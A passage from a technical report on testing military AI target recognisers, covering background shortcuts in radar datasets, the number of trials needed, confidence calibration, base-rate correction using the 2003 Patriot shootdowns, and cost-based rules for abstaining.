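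ATRNet-STAR, the dataset that Liu and colleagues built to replace it, shows 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, at four depression angles and in two radar bands. In its standard test, a modern network called ConvNeXt got 96.0% right. But the shortcut works here too. Shaya's version of ConvNeXt still got 63.3% right with the vehicle removed, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

Part of the trouble is that the standard test assigns images to training and testing at random. Shaya points out that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. A random division puts some of these in each set, so the network is tested partly on images very like those it was trained on.

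### New scenes, angles and classes

Liu and colleagues also ran tests in which one condition differed between training and testing. For ConvNeXt, some changes mattered far more than others.

| What changed between training and testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random division) | 96.0% |
| Radar band | 88.4% |
| Polarisation, the orientation of the radar waves | 83.1% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 30° | 63.2% |
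| Depression angle, from 15° to 45° | 45.1% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 60° | 21.3% |
| Direction of view, from one sixth of the circle to the rest | 21.1% |
| Scene, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 16.5% |

The later rows also involve less training data than the first, which exaggerates the drop. But this can't be the main cause, because accuracy stayed at 88.4% in the test with a new radar band, which used only about 40% of the standard amount of training data. None of the ten methods Liu and colleagues compared got more than 33.6% right on new scenes.

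The background explains some of the failure on new scenes. In Shaya's repeat of that test, accuracy on new scenes was 22.8% with the whole image and 30.8% with the background hidden. The background had helped the network in the training scenes but reduced its accuracy elsewhere. Even with the background hidden, accuracy fell from 94.7% in the training scenes to 30.8% in the new ones, so most of the loss must have another cause. Liu and colleagues describe a likely cause, which is that nearby buildings and trees block part of a vehicle's echo or add their own echoes to it, changing the appearance of the vehicle itself.

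A larger pretrained model did not solve the problem. Shaya tested SARATR-X, which had been trained on about 180,000 radar images before being adapted to these vehicles. Its standard scores were about the same as ConvNeXt's, but it scored 4 to 6 points higher than ConvNeXt with the vehicle removed, a sign that it relied more on the background. It got only 16.8% right on new scenes. Liu and colleagues found SARATR-X slightly ahead of ConvNeXt on new scenes, so the ranking of the two is unsettled, but both did badly in both studies.

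Shaya varied the depression angles in the training data while keeping it at 230 images per class. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. A network trained only at 30° scored 71.0% at 45°, and one trained half at 15° and half at 30° scored 63.9%. Adding angles might work better with more images at each angle, but Shaya did not test this.

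The most worrying result for target recognition is that completing the training data for some vehicles can make recognition of others worse. Armed forces will often have images of their own vehicles from every angle and of an enemy's from only a few. Shaya imitated this by training a network on 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60°, and on another ten at 15° only. At 60°, the network recognised those ten types only 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when Shaya left out the 60° images for all 40 types. In about 98% of its mistakes on the ten types, the network labelled the vehicle as one of the other 30. It had apparently learned that a steep view meant one of the types it had been trained on from that angle.

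The recogniser got 68.6% right on the 30 types with full coverage, so a tester who checked only those types would have thought it fairly good at 60°. If an army had full coverage of its enemy's tanks but not of an ally's, the same effect could lead the recogniser to misidentify the ally's tanks as hostile.

### Confidence when the sea changes

Shaya calls these mistakes confident but reports no confidence scores. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured such scores in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, using 71 radar recordings of the sea off Yantai, China. The recordings lasted about a minute each and were taken hourly over three days in November 2022. The researchers trained each of eight networks on a single recording and tested it on the other 70. The radar and its location stayed the same, and the recordings differed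 mainly in the echo from the waves.

If the scores were calibrated, a network's average confidence on a recording would match its accuracy there. On average the two differed by 32 percentage points when the network only had to detect a target, and by 38 when it also had to identify it as one of four kinds. The networks were mostly too confident, and the gap was widest where they made the most errors. These averages give equal weight to easy and hard conditions, so the gap on a typical recording may have been smaller, and one of the four kinds of target was simulated. Despite these limitations, a change in the waves was enough to make the score useless as a warning.

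### A test procedure

A test plan should begin with a list of the conditions the system may meet. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of object detectors in new settings, sorts the possible changes by cause. Weather, light and sensors alter how objects look, and a new region alters the surroundings and the mix of objects. Past shootdowns suggest more specific entries. A plan for a system like Patriot should include friendly aircraft descending towards the radar without answering IFF, and several radars with overlapping coverage. A plan for a warship should include an airliner climbing out of an airport that military aircraft also use.

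Next, the testers should hold whole conditions out of training. If snow is on the list, they remove every image with snow, train the network on the rest and test it on the snow images. They then do the same with a site, a sensor or a range of angles. This shows how well the system handles a condition it wasn't prepared for, which is the closest anyone can get to testing for surprises. The developers can add the snow images to the training data afterwards, but the testers can then no longer use snow as the surprise. Maven's retraining for Ukraine probably improved it there, but its users would have learned little from that about how it would perform in the Philippines. The testers should also run Shaya's checks, with the vehicle or the background hidden, at this stage. These checks need only two extra training runs for each setting.

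The test also needs objects that the classifier has no class for, such as allied equipment, civilian vehicles, wrecks and decoys. Testers have to decide beforehand what the right output for these objects is, usually "unknown" or a low score, or the accuracy figure will leave them out. Which objects to include depends on the intended use. Manson has heard the argument that in a declared war zone at sea, where civilian ships have had time to leave, an algorithm is good enough if it can tell that something is there. A test for that use should include friendly warships and fishing boats that stayed.

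Testers should report results separately for each condition. Suppose a classifier gets 97% right on 900 images in clear weather and 40% right on 100 images in snow. The overall figure is 91.3%, which hides the failure in snow. For each condition, the people writing firing rules need the rates of false hostiles and missed threats, the share of objects left as unknown, and the average confidence of right and wrong answers. Deshmukh and colleagues also recommend measuring each stage of the system in the new conditions, because a classifier can't identify an object that the detection stage missed. Testers need to know which stage failed because missed detections and wrong labels require different fixes.

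### How many trials are enough

A system that makes no errors in a test may still make them in use. If its true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. When that chance is 5% or less, a clean result is evidence, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below p. Solving for the number of trials gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

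because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for a small p, that of 1 − p is about −p. A single error in the test raises the requirement to about 4.7/p.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

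To limit false hostiles, testers must use a friendly object, a civilian object or an empty scene in every one of these trials, because an enemy target cannot produce a false hostile. They need a separate set of enemy targets to measure missed threats.

Even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots had potentially millions of occasions to observe friendly aircraft in the 2003 war. At that error rate, a million such observations would produce about 100 cases of a friendly aircraft being identified as hostile. Testers would need some 3 million trials without an error to show that fewer than one such case would be expected in a million observations.

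Independence is the harder requirement. A camera that films one tank for 20 minutes at 25 frames a second produces 30,000 images, but they all show the same tank on the same ground and day. If the network is right about one frame, it will probably be right about the next. For an error that depends on the weather, the number of trials is closer to the number of separate days. Each recording in Zang and colleagues' data contains 131,072 radar pulses, but there are only 71 recordings. If a detector got through all of them without a serious failure, the formula would support a failure rate below about 4% per recording, and even that is optimistic because all the recordings were made over the same three days.

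The requirement also applies to each condition separately. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 in each of 20 conditions takes about 600,000 trials, and no armed force is likely to fly that many. Large failures, however, show up in far fewer trials. A program that is right only 25% of the time has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting ten independent images in a row right. A few images from the second sensor would have exposed the Air Force program's weakness.

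It makes sense to run short tests in as many conditions as possible first, and to keep the long ones for conditions in which the system may influence a decision to fire. Where testers can manage only 300 trials without an error, the rules should allow for an error rate as high as 1%. These figures hold only if the objects in the test resemble those in the war, and an enemy who learns what fools the system will try to make them differ.

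### What simulation can add

Simulation can supply some of the missing trials. Engineers can show the recogniser a model of an enemy vehicle from every angle, change one factor at a time, and repeat situations that would be too dangerous to stage with real aircraft. Defense One reports that researchers also increasingly rely on artificially generated images for training.

Simulated radar images, however, do not look quite like real ones. Liu and colleagues list differences in the background, in how the target scatters radar waves and in speckle, a grainy noise. One set of 63,900 simulated images covers 355 types of target and includes noise and shadows, but no objects that partly hide the target. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the gap between simulated and real images often limits the direct use of simulated data. Engineers who use the same simulator for training and testing also repeat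 the mistake of the MSTAR test, because the network can learn the simulator's quirks.

For the same reason, 30,000 error-free trials in a simulator put an upper limit on the error rate in the simulator, not in the field. Testers can estimate the difference by recreating field trials in the simulator and comparing the network's answers and scores on both. The estimate covers only conditions they have also tested in the field.

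A simulator also contains only the problems that its programmers thought of. If they left out electromagnetic interference of the kind that caused the false missile track in Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, any number of runs could show no fault. A failure in simulation is more useful than a success, because engineers can check it with a few live trials and fix it if it is real.

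## Calibrating confidence when enemies are rare

Engineers can use answers from a field test, each marked right or wrong, to correct a system's confidence scores, so that answers displayed at 90% are right about 90% of the time. Even the corrected scores may mislead a crew, because test sets often contain many enemy targets, while in many wars almost everything a sensor detects is friendly, civilian or nothing at all. A confidence score for an enemy identification that was accurate in the test can then be far too high.

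### Measuring calibration

Suppose a classifier has given 1,000 answers at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 180 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each group against its confidence. For a calibrated classifier, every point lies on the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. All three points here lie below it, so the classifier is overconfident at every level. Real scores take many values, so engineers sort them into bins, such as 0.9 to 1.0, and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence.

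Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. For N answers in B bins, with n_b answers in bin b,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

where acc_b is the accuracy in the bin and conf_b is its average confidence. The last column of the table adds up to 0.08, so confidence and accuracy differ by 8 percentage points on average.

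That average can hide a serious fault. Suppose 500 of the answers at 0.95 came from clear weather, where the classifier got 480 right, and the other 100 came from snow, where it got 60 right. The overall accuracy is still the 0.90 in the table. The scores are one point too low in clear weather and 35 points too high in snow, but neither the diagram nor the ECE shows this difference.

Rare labels have little effect on the expected calibration error (ECE) because it is averaged over all tracks. If a classifier labels 10 of 10,000 tracks hostile at a score of 0.95, and only two of them are hostile, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.75. Those ten tracks add just 0.00075 to the ECE, although they are the ones a crew might fire at. In *Query2Uncertainty*, a study of detectors for driverless cars, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) address this by calculating the error for each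 class and then averaging the classes equally.

ECE also ignores direction, so an underconfident classifier and an overconfident one can have the same ECE. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (Meng, Quan and colleagues, 2026) compared networks that map land cover from satellite images. A plot of accuracy minus confidence showed that one network was consistently overconfident under cloud. Its ECE was 0.0133 in clear areas and 0.0120 under cloud, so ECE alone would not have revealed the problem. These errors are small, but the direction of error matters more for a weapon than for a map.

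The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, does not need bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. The classifier in the table scores 0.1595, of which only 0.0085 comes from the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The remaining 0.151 arises because each group contains both right and wrong answers, and recalibrating the three confidence scores cannot separate them.

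This second part guards against forecasts that cheat by giving every case the same score. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that such a forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. If the classifier attached 0.77, its overall accuracy, to all 1,000 answers, its ECE would fall to zero, but its Brier score would rise to 0.177. A test report should therefore give both measures, along with a reliability diagram for each condition and for the "hostile" label alone.

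### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest common way to correct the scores. Chuan Guo and colleagues introduced it in 2017 along with the modern method of estimating ECE, according to *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026). Engineers train the network, freeze it, and run it on labelled examples that it has not seen. They then look for a single number T, the temperature, that makes the scores fit those labels best. The usual measure of fit is the average of −log(p), where p is the score that the network gave to the correct class. This penalty grows quickly when the network was confident and wrong. In use, the software divides every raw output z by T before applying softmax:

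$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

The three-class classifier in the earlier example had raw outputs of 4.0 for missile, 2.0 for fighter and 0.5 for helicopter, which gave scores of 0.86, 0.12 and 0.03. Dividing the outputs by a temperature of T = 2 gives 2.0, 1.0 and 0.25, and the scores become 0.65, 0.24 and 0.11. A temperature above 1 spreads the scores more evenly across the classes, and one below 1 concentrates them on the top class.

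Missile is still first, fighter second and helicopter third. Dividing every output by the same positive number never changes their order, so the classifier gives the same answers as before, including the wrong ones. It also cannot tell the weather balloon in that example from the missile, because both get the same scores at any temperature.

A single temperature may not even correct all the scores in the table above. If that classifier had only two classes, a temperature of 1.34 would lower 0.95 to the correct 0.90, but lowering 0.75 to 0.60 would require 2.71, and no finite temperature could lower 0.55 to 0.50. The best-fitting temperature, about 1.45, turns the three scores into 0.88, 0.68 and 0.53. It cuts the ECE from 0.08 to about 0.04 but leaves the middle group 8 points overconfident.

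How well the temperature works also depends on the examples used to choose it. Engineers who choose it using clear-weather images learn how much to lower the scores in clear weather. To choose one for snow, they need correctly labeled images of snow, which are hard to get for a front line where nobody has fought yet.

### Calibration in changed conditions

Dong, Jiang and Yang (*Expectation Consistency Loss*, 2026) measured how much this matters by training networks to read handwritten digits and then testing them on photographs of house numbers. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) on the photographs.

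| Network | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Best method without labels | Calibration with house-number labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 61.9% | 61.3% | 21.5% | 1.0% |
| ResNet20 | 68.2% | 68.1% | 36.8% | 0.5% |
| DenseNet40 | 80.8% | 77.2% | 38.4% | 0.9% |

In practice, an ECE near 80% means that the network is very confident and nearly always wrong. Temperature scaling barely helped. Labels from the new conditions almost eliminated the calibration error, so the problem was the missing labels rather than a limit on how well these networks can be calibrated. Dong and colleagues' own method, shown in the fourth column, uses unlabelled photographs of house numbers during training. It reduced the error a great deal, but the remaining 21 to 38 points are still far too many for a weapon.

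Dong and colleagues also proved that calibration can survive a change in conditions. If the change affects only which inputs turn up, and not what each input means, calibration survives as long as predictions with the same score are right equally often in the old and new conditions. This is less strict than requiring the two sets of images to look alike, but nobody can check it directly without labels from the new conditions.

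Methods that don't use such labels have to estimate the accuracy, and they tend to overestimate it. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) found this in existing methods that rely on data from the original conditions. It proposes estimating the accuracy from unlabelled data collected in the new conditions. That estimate covers a whole dataset, so it could probably be used to detect that a classifier is doing badly in a new region, but not to identify which of its answers to distrust.

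Detectors are harder to calibrate than classifiers because they also have to find the object. Expected calibration error (ECE) for detectors uses precision, the share of detections that match a real object, instead of accuracy. Missed objects get no confidence score and do not count, so a detector could miss half the tanks in a valley and still be perfectly calibrated.

Beemelmanns and colleagues calibrated a camera-based detector on ordinary street scenes and then tested it on images with ten kinds of artificial corruption.

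| Calibration method | ECE, ordinary images | ECE, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| Temperature scaling | 7.9% | 12.3% |
| Isotonic regression, separate for each class | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| The same, adjusted for unfamiliar objects | 3.0% | 7.2% |

Isotonic regression replaces each score with the precision observed at similar scores, while ensuring that a higher score never gets a lower value. It did much better than temperature scaling, mainly because it treated each class separately, but the error still more than doubled on corrupted images. The last row adds Beemelmanns and colleagues' own method, which measures how far an object's internal representation lies from those in the training data and adjusts the object's score accordingly. The gain was slight here but larger when they calibrated on data from Boston and tested on data from Singapore, where the error fell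 from 5.1% to 3.6%.

All these errors are larger when the measure also compares confidence with how accurately the detector placed the object. On ordinary images, the uncalibrated error rose from 8.6% to 27.2%, and no method brought it below 22%. This would matter for a weapon that uses the detected position to aim.

The ranking of methods may not hold for military images. On the MSTAR radar images of military vehicles, *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that isotonic regression helped little or made the scores worse. This may be because MSTAR has only 3,671 images, and a flexible method can overfit a small sample. Zhou and colleagues still list reliable uncertainty estimates as future work for radar target recognition.

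Good calibration also does not recover information the sensor has lost. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on street scenes with artificial fog. Recalibration nearly halved the error in the confidence scores, but the detector still located objects less accurately than in clear air. In the paper's own tests, a confidence threshold chosen to miss at most 20% of objects on clear days missed 28% to 36% at night. Lowering the threshold enough to meet the 20% limit at night produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

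### Correcting for the base rate

A confidence score is calibrated for a particular mix of objects. If half the objects in the training data were hostile, the score is right for settings where half of all objects are hostile. When enemies are rarer, the same evidence justifies less confidence that an object is hostile.

Odds make the correction simple. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so 0.95 is 19 to 1. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an object is hostile equal its prior odds, which reflect the base rate, multiplied by the strength of the evidence about that object. The classifier's score contains the prior odds of its training data. Dividing these out and multiplying by the prior odds in the field gives

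$$\frac{p_{\text{true}}}{1-p_{\text{true}}} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\text{field prior odds}}{\text{training prior odds}}$$

where s is the calibrated score for "hostile". Take a score of 0.95 from a classifier trained on equal numbers of friends and enemies, and suppose friends outnumber enemies 4,000 to 1 in the field. The true odds are 19 × 1/4,000 = 0.00475, a probability of about 0.5%. Of some 211 objects with that score, one would be hostile.

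An object would need a score of 0.99975 to have even a 50% chance of being hostile. Engineers would struggle to verify such a score. Showing that answers at that score are wrong no more than once in 4,000 takes about 12,000 independent answers without a mistake, by the rule of three for error-free trials.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers often give overconfident probabilities, which need calibrating before anyone adjusts them for a new mix of classes. If answers scored 0.95 are right 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 instead of 19 to 1, and the probability after the base-rate correction falls by more than half, to 0.2%. Engineers who have already calibrated the scores on data with the field's mix of friends and enemies should not also apply the base-rate correction, because that would count the rarity of enemies twice.

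The relevant base rate is the share of enemies among the objects the classifier has to judge. Suppose a battery sends the classifier only the tracks that do not answer IFF, and that 2% of friends and all enemies are silent. Friends then outnumber enemies 80 to 1 among those tracks, rather than 4,000 to 1, and a score of 0.95 corresponds to a 19% probability that the track is an enemy. This calculation is valid only if the classifier did not use the missing reply in its score.

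The formula assumes that the appearance of each class stays the same and only the proportions change. Flores and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for many diseases, which produce the same signs whether they are common or rare. The assumption is less safe in war, where snow changes how a tank looks, an enemy can fit decoys or alter its tactics, and the mix within the friendly class can change. For example, most friendly aircraft in a training set may be cruising, while most of those near an air base are climbing or descending. The formula is then correcting a score that already gives the evidence the wrong weight.

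*Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) gives a partial check on the assumption that only the proportions of enemies and friends differ between training and the field. If the assumption is true, the chance that a random enemy scores higher than a random friend must be the same in both settings. A difference proves the assumption false, but it could still be false if the chances match. The check also needs labelled examples of enemies from the field, and there are very few of these in a war like that of 2003.

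### The base rate in 2003

The Defense Science Board compared the nine ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged in Iraq with the coalition's 41,000 sorties, and described the ratio as 4,000 friends to each enemy. Patriot gave no confidence score, so correcting for this ratio can't reconstruct what its display should have shown, but the same arithmetic applies to its results.

Two shootdowns in 41,000 friendly sorties is a low error rate, about 1 in 20,000, but they were two of only 11 Patriot engagements, or 18%. Hawley gives the 18% figure as the reason the Army asked for a study of its crews. The first rate is the chance that a friendly sortie ended in a Patriot shootdown, and the second is the chance that a Patriot engagement was a mistake. Bayes' theorem connects them. Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended and 1 in 20,500 friendly sorties, so such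 a missile was 20,500 times as likely to be engaged as a friendly sortie. Multiplying this ratio by the prior odds of 9 to 41,000 gives odds of 4.5 to 1 that an engaged target was a missile, or nine missiles for every two aircraft.

For 95% of engagements to be against real missiles, Patriots could have shot down no more than about one aircraft in 87,000 sorties. For 99%, the limit would have been roughly one in 450,000. Anyone who writes a permitted error rate into a contract should first work out what it implies at the expected base rate, because even a rate that looks very low may mean that one engagement in five is a mistake.

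Sorties are a rough denominator because many flights never came near a Patriot, while others passed several batteries. With millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, the error rate per observation was perhaps one in a million or lower. The enemy count is also rough. Including the six Iraqi missiles that Patriots did not engage lowers the ratio of friendly sorties to enemy missiles to about 2,700 to 1.

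One of the two errors, the F/A-18 shootdown, may not belong in the calculation. If it began with a false track, as in Hawley's later account, engineers would have to measure such errors per hour of radar operation rather than per sortie, because a false track doesn't correspond to a real aircraft.

The figures are also uncertain because they are based on two events. If shootdowns happen independently, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 1 in 170,000 sorties to 1 in 6,000. For the share of engagements that were mistakes, the interval is 2% to 52%.

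The base rate was even lower for anti-radiation missiles, since Patriots engaged no real ones. The Tornado's crew were killed because their aircraft was labeled as one. Planners could not have known beforehand that none would appear, and a base rate of zero would have been reckless because it would have meant ignoring any evidence of an attack. But even if they had expected one such missile during the war, a score of 0.95 from balanced data would have meant a probability of about 0.05%. A single base rate for "hostile" would have hidden how much rarer these missiles were than the threat Iraq was using.

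### When nobody knows the base rate

An air defence officer might reply that nobody knows the base rate in a war and that it changes by the hour. Friends may outnumber enemies by thousands to one on a quiet night but be about equal in number a few minutes after a warning of missile launches. A fixed correction of 4,000 to 1 would then make the crew doubt a real attack.

The officer is right about the facts, but they do not justify using the uncorrected score, because using it also means assuming a base rate, the one in the training data. It is better to show the result for a range of base rates.

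| Friends per enemy | Probability of hostile, score 0.95 | Probability of hostile, score 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 66% | 99% |
| 100 | 16% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 0.5% | 20% |

If intelligence officers are sure only that the ratio lies between 1 and 100, a score of 0.999 means the object is an enemy with a probability of at least 91%, and the exact ratio hardly matters. For a score of 0.95, the probability could be anything from 16% to 95%, so the crew needs either a better estimate of the ratio or more evidence about the object. The table also shows that strong evidence can outweigh a low base rate. For example, an object's speed and path can be thousands of times more likely if it is a ballistic missile than if it is an aircraft.

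Flores and colleagues use such a range to compare medical classifiers. Experts set a lower and an upper limit on how common a disease is, and the method averages each classifier's performance between them. It gives equal weight to equal steps in the logarithm of the odds, so for a range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, about half the weight falls on rates above 1 in 1,000 and half on rates below. Even cautious limits usually rule out most possible rates, and the classifier then needs good calibration only for the scores that matter within those limits. The average is better suited to choosing between two recognisers than to deciding whether to fire, because it can hide terrible results when enemies are rarest. Firing rules should therefore use the results at both ends of the range.

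Someone still has to choose the limits, and a crew that expects an attack will tend to set them high. The operator who shot down Flight 752 had received several warnings of cruise missiles that night. With a high enough prior, the corrected confidence would still have supported his mistake.

Software can also estimate the base rate from the classifier's own output. Hu and Barria (2025) present a method for this in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*. In outline, it starts with a guess at the share of each class, corrects the classifier's scores accordingly, averages the corrected scores to get a better guess, and repeats. One version updates the estimate after every new object. On everyday photographs, the method's estimates were up to 12% closer to the truth than those of earlier methods, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions.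 Hu and Barria also show that a faster response to change makes the estimate less accurate.

This approach has a dangerous weakness in air defence. Like the correction, it assumes that each class looks the same as it did in training. If returning jets begin to resemble missiles, the software will overestimate how common missiles are and raise the score of the next jet. It would also learn slowly, because at the rate of flying in 2003, a system that saw every sortie would have met one enemy about every three days. Hourly estimates during an attack would therefore have had to come from launch warnings and intelligence.

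## Deciding when the system must abstain

Even when the system's probability is accurate, the crew must still decide whether to fire. If a track is 60% likely to be hostile, firing will often kill friendly forces and holding fire will often let an attack through. The system can instead abstain, declining to classify the track and passing it to a person or a default action. Abstaining has drawbacks too, so the rules must state how uncertain the system has to be before it abstains and what happens to the track next.

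### A threshold based on costs

The standard rule comes from a 1970 paper by Chow, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) builds on. Chow assigned a penalty to each kind of error and another to abstaining. The best policy is to give the answer with the lowest expected penalty, unless the penalty for abstaining is lower still.

Suppose that shooting a friend costs 10, missing a threat costs 1 and referring the track to a person costs r. Let p be the probability that the track is hostile. Firing is a mistake only if the track is friendly, so its expected cost is 10(1 − p). Holding fire is a mistake only if the track is hostile, so its expected cost is p. Referral is the cheapest choice when r is below both, which means that

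$$r < p < 1-\frac{r}{10}$$

With r = 0.2, the system should refer any track with a probability between 0.2 and 0.98.

| Probability of hostile | Cost of firing | Cost of holding | Cost of referring | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9.0 | 0.10 | 0.2 | Hold |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 0.2 | Refer |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.2 | Refer |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.2 | Fire |

At p = 0.95, a system that could not refer the track would fire. Firing and holding have the same expected loss, about 0.91, when p is 10/11. This is the largest expected loss that referral can avoid. If r is higher than 0.91, referral is never worthwhile, and the system should fire when p is above 10/11 and hold when it is below.

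The probability has to be accurate mainly near the thresholds. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this for two errors of equal cost. With a rejection cost of 0.2, the system gives the positive answer whenever its probability exceeds 0.8, whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. For the weapon in the table, engineers should test calibration hardest around 0.2 and 0.98. Before that, they have to correct for the base rate, because when enemies are rare, a track whose corrected probability is near the lower threshold can have a raw score above the upper one.

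### Short warnings and the choice of costs

A fixed referral cost ignores the main danger of delay in air defence, which is that a missile may hit while the operator is deciding. Waiting does little harm if the track is friendly. If d is the chance that a threat gets through because of the delay, the cost of referral becomes r₀ + dp, where p is the probability that the track is hostile and r₀ covers the operator's time and mistakes. If r₀ is 0.2 and the delay lets half of all threats through, the system should refer tracks with p between 0.4 and 0.93. With the same r₀, it should refer none once d exceeds about 0.78.

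When there is very little warning, asking a person can stop being worthwhile, but that does not justify firing at whatever is there. With these penalties, the system must still hold fire when its confidence is below 0.91. The formula also does not account for new evidence that may arrive during a delay, as it probably would have for the crew that shot down the Tornado.

Setting the costs requires a judgement about lives. Franc and colleagues note that the cost of rejection is hard to set when it is measured in different units from the cost of an error. Here, rejection takes minutes of an officer's time, while an error can kill an aircrew. The ratio between the costs of the two errors matters even more. If a missed threat costs 1,000 and a mistaken shot 10, which is close to Bertuccelli's rough estimate for Patriot, a system without referral should fire whenever the probability that the target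 is a threat exceeds 1%. With the costs in the table, that threshold is 91%.

Software that picks the likelier class fires whenever the probability of a threat exceeds 50%, which treats missing a threat and shooting a friend as equally bad. An engineer can easily make that choice by accident, and shouldn't. The commander who issues the rules of engagement should set the ratio between the two errors before the operation, separately for each kind of threat and each thing the battery defends. Taylor and colleagues suggest asking how many false alarms the commander would accept to avoid one missed object, a question that can be answered without knowing statistics. If the answer is λ, the system should fire only when the probability of a threat exceeds 1/(1 + λ). The table's figures imply a λ of 0.1, so a commander who adopts them is willing to miss ten threats to avoid shooting one friend. Some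 commanders would reject that ratio once they saw it in this form. The legal rule on doubtful targets may also forbid a shot even when the probability is above the threshold.

### Selective classification

Commanders who cannot put a number on the harm of referral can set a limit instead. In selective classification, a system answers only some cases. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is the average harm from its errors per answered case. Commanders can fix the highest acceptable risk and maximize coverage, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and minimize risk. Franc and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, in which the system answers the cases with the lowest expected harm from error and rejects the rest.

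Suppose that a classifier has given 1,000 test answers, 100 of them wrong, and that every error costs 1.

| Lowest confidence answered | Answers | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Upper limit on true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 10% | 11.7% |
| 0.70 | 800 | 80% | 40 | 5% | 6.5% |
| 0.90 | 500 | 50% | 10 | 2% | 3.4% |
| 0.99 | 200 | 20% | 2 | 1% | 3.1% |

A plot of selective risk against coverage is called a risk-coverage curve. Here the risk falls quickly as the system answers less often, because the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well. If the score could not separate them, the risk would stay near 10% at every level of coverage.

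The last column gives the highest error rate compatible with the test at 95% confidence, for a threshold chosen beforehand. According to *ShiftGuard* (2026), Geifman and El-Yaniv used a binomial limit of this kind to choose a threshold with a guaranteed risk. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 halves the observed risk but hardly changes the guaranteed risk, because only 200 answers remain. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) report the same problem. The accuracy they could guarantee eventually fell as they rejected more images, and it was higher with 10,000 labelled images than with 1,000.

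Staffing also limits the choice. If a radar follows 200 tracks an hour and officers can examine 40, the system has to classify at least 80% of the tracks itself, which carries a 5% risk according to the table. Reducing the risk to 2% would require officers to examine 100 tracks an hour. They would receive the difficult cases, and may not handle them any better than the classifier does. A test report should also separate the errors by type, since all ten errors in the 0.90 row could be friends labelled hostile.

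The curve holds only for conditions like those of the test. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested this on simple data with artificial changes and on cancer images from a hospital system outside the training set. As the artificial changes grew, the classifier got worse at selecting the easy cases to answer. Temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but did not close the gap between the classifier's selections and the best possible ones.

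### Conformal prediction

A classifier normally names one class. Conformal prediction produces a set of classes, large when the network is unsure and small when it is not. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Engineers set aside n labelled examples that the network has not seen, say 500, and choose an error rate α, say 10%.
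2. For each example they calculate 1 minus the softmax score of the correct class, which is large when the network was badly wrong.
3. They sort these numbers from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is the 451st. Call it q.
4. For each new object, the software lists every class with a score of at least 1 − q.

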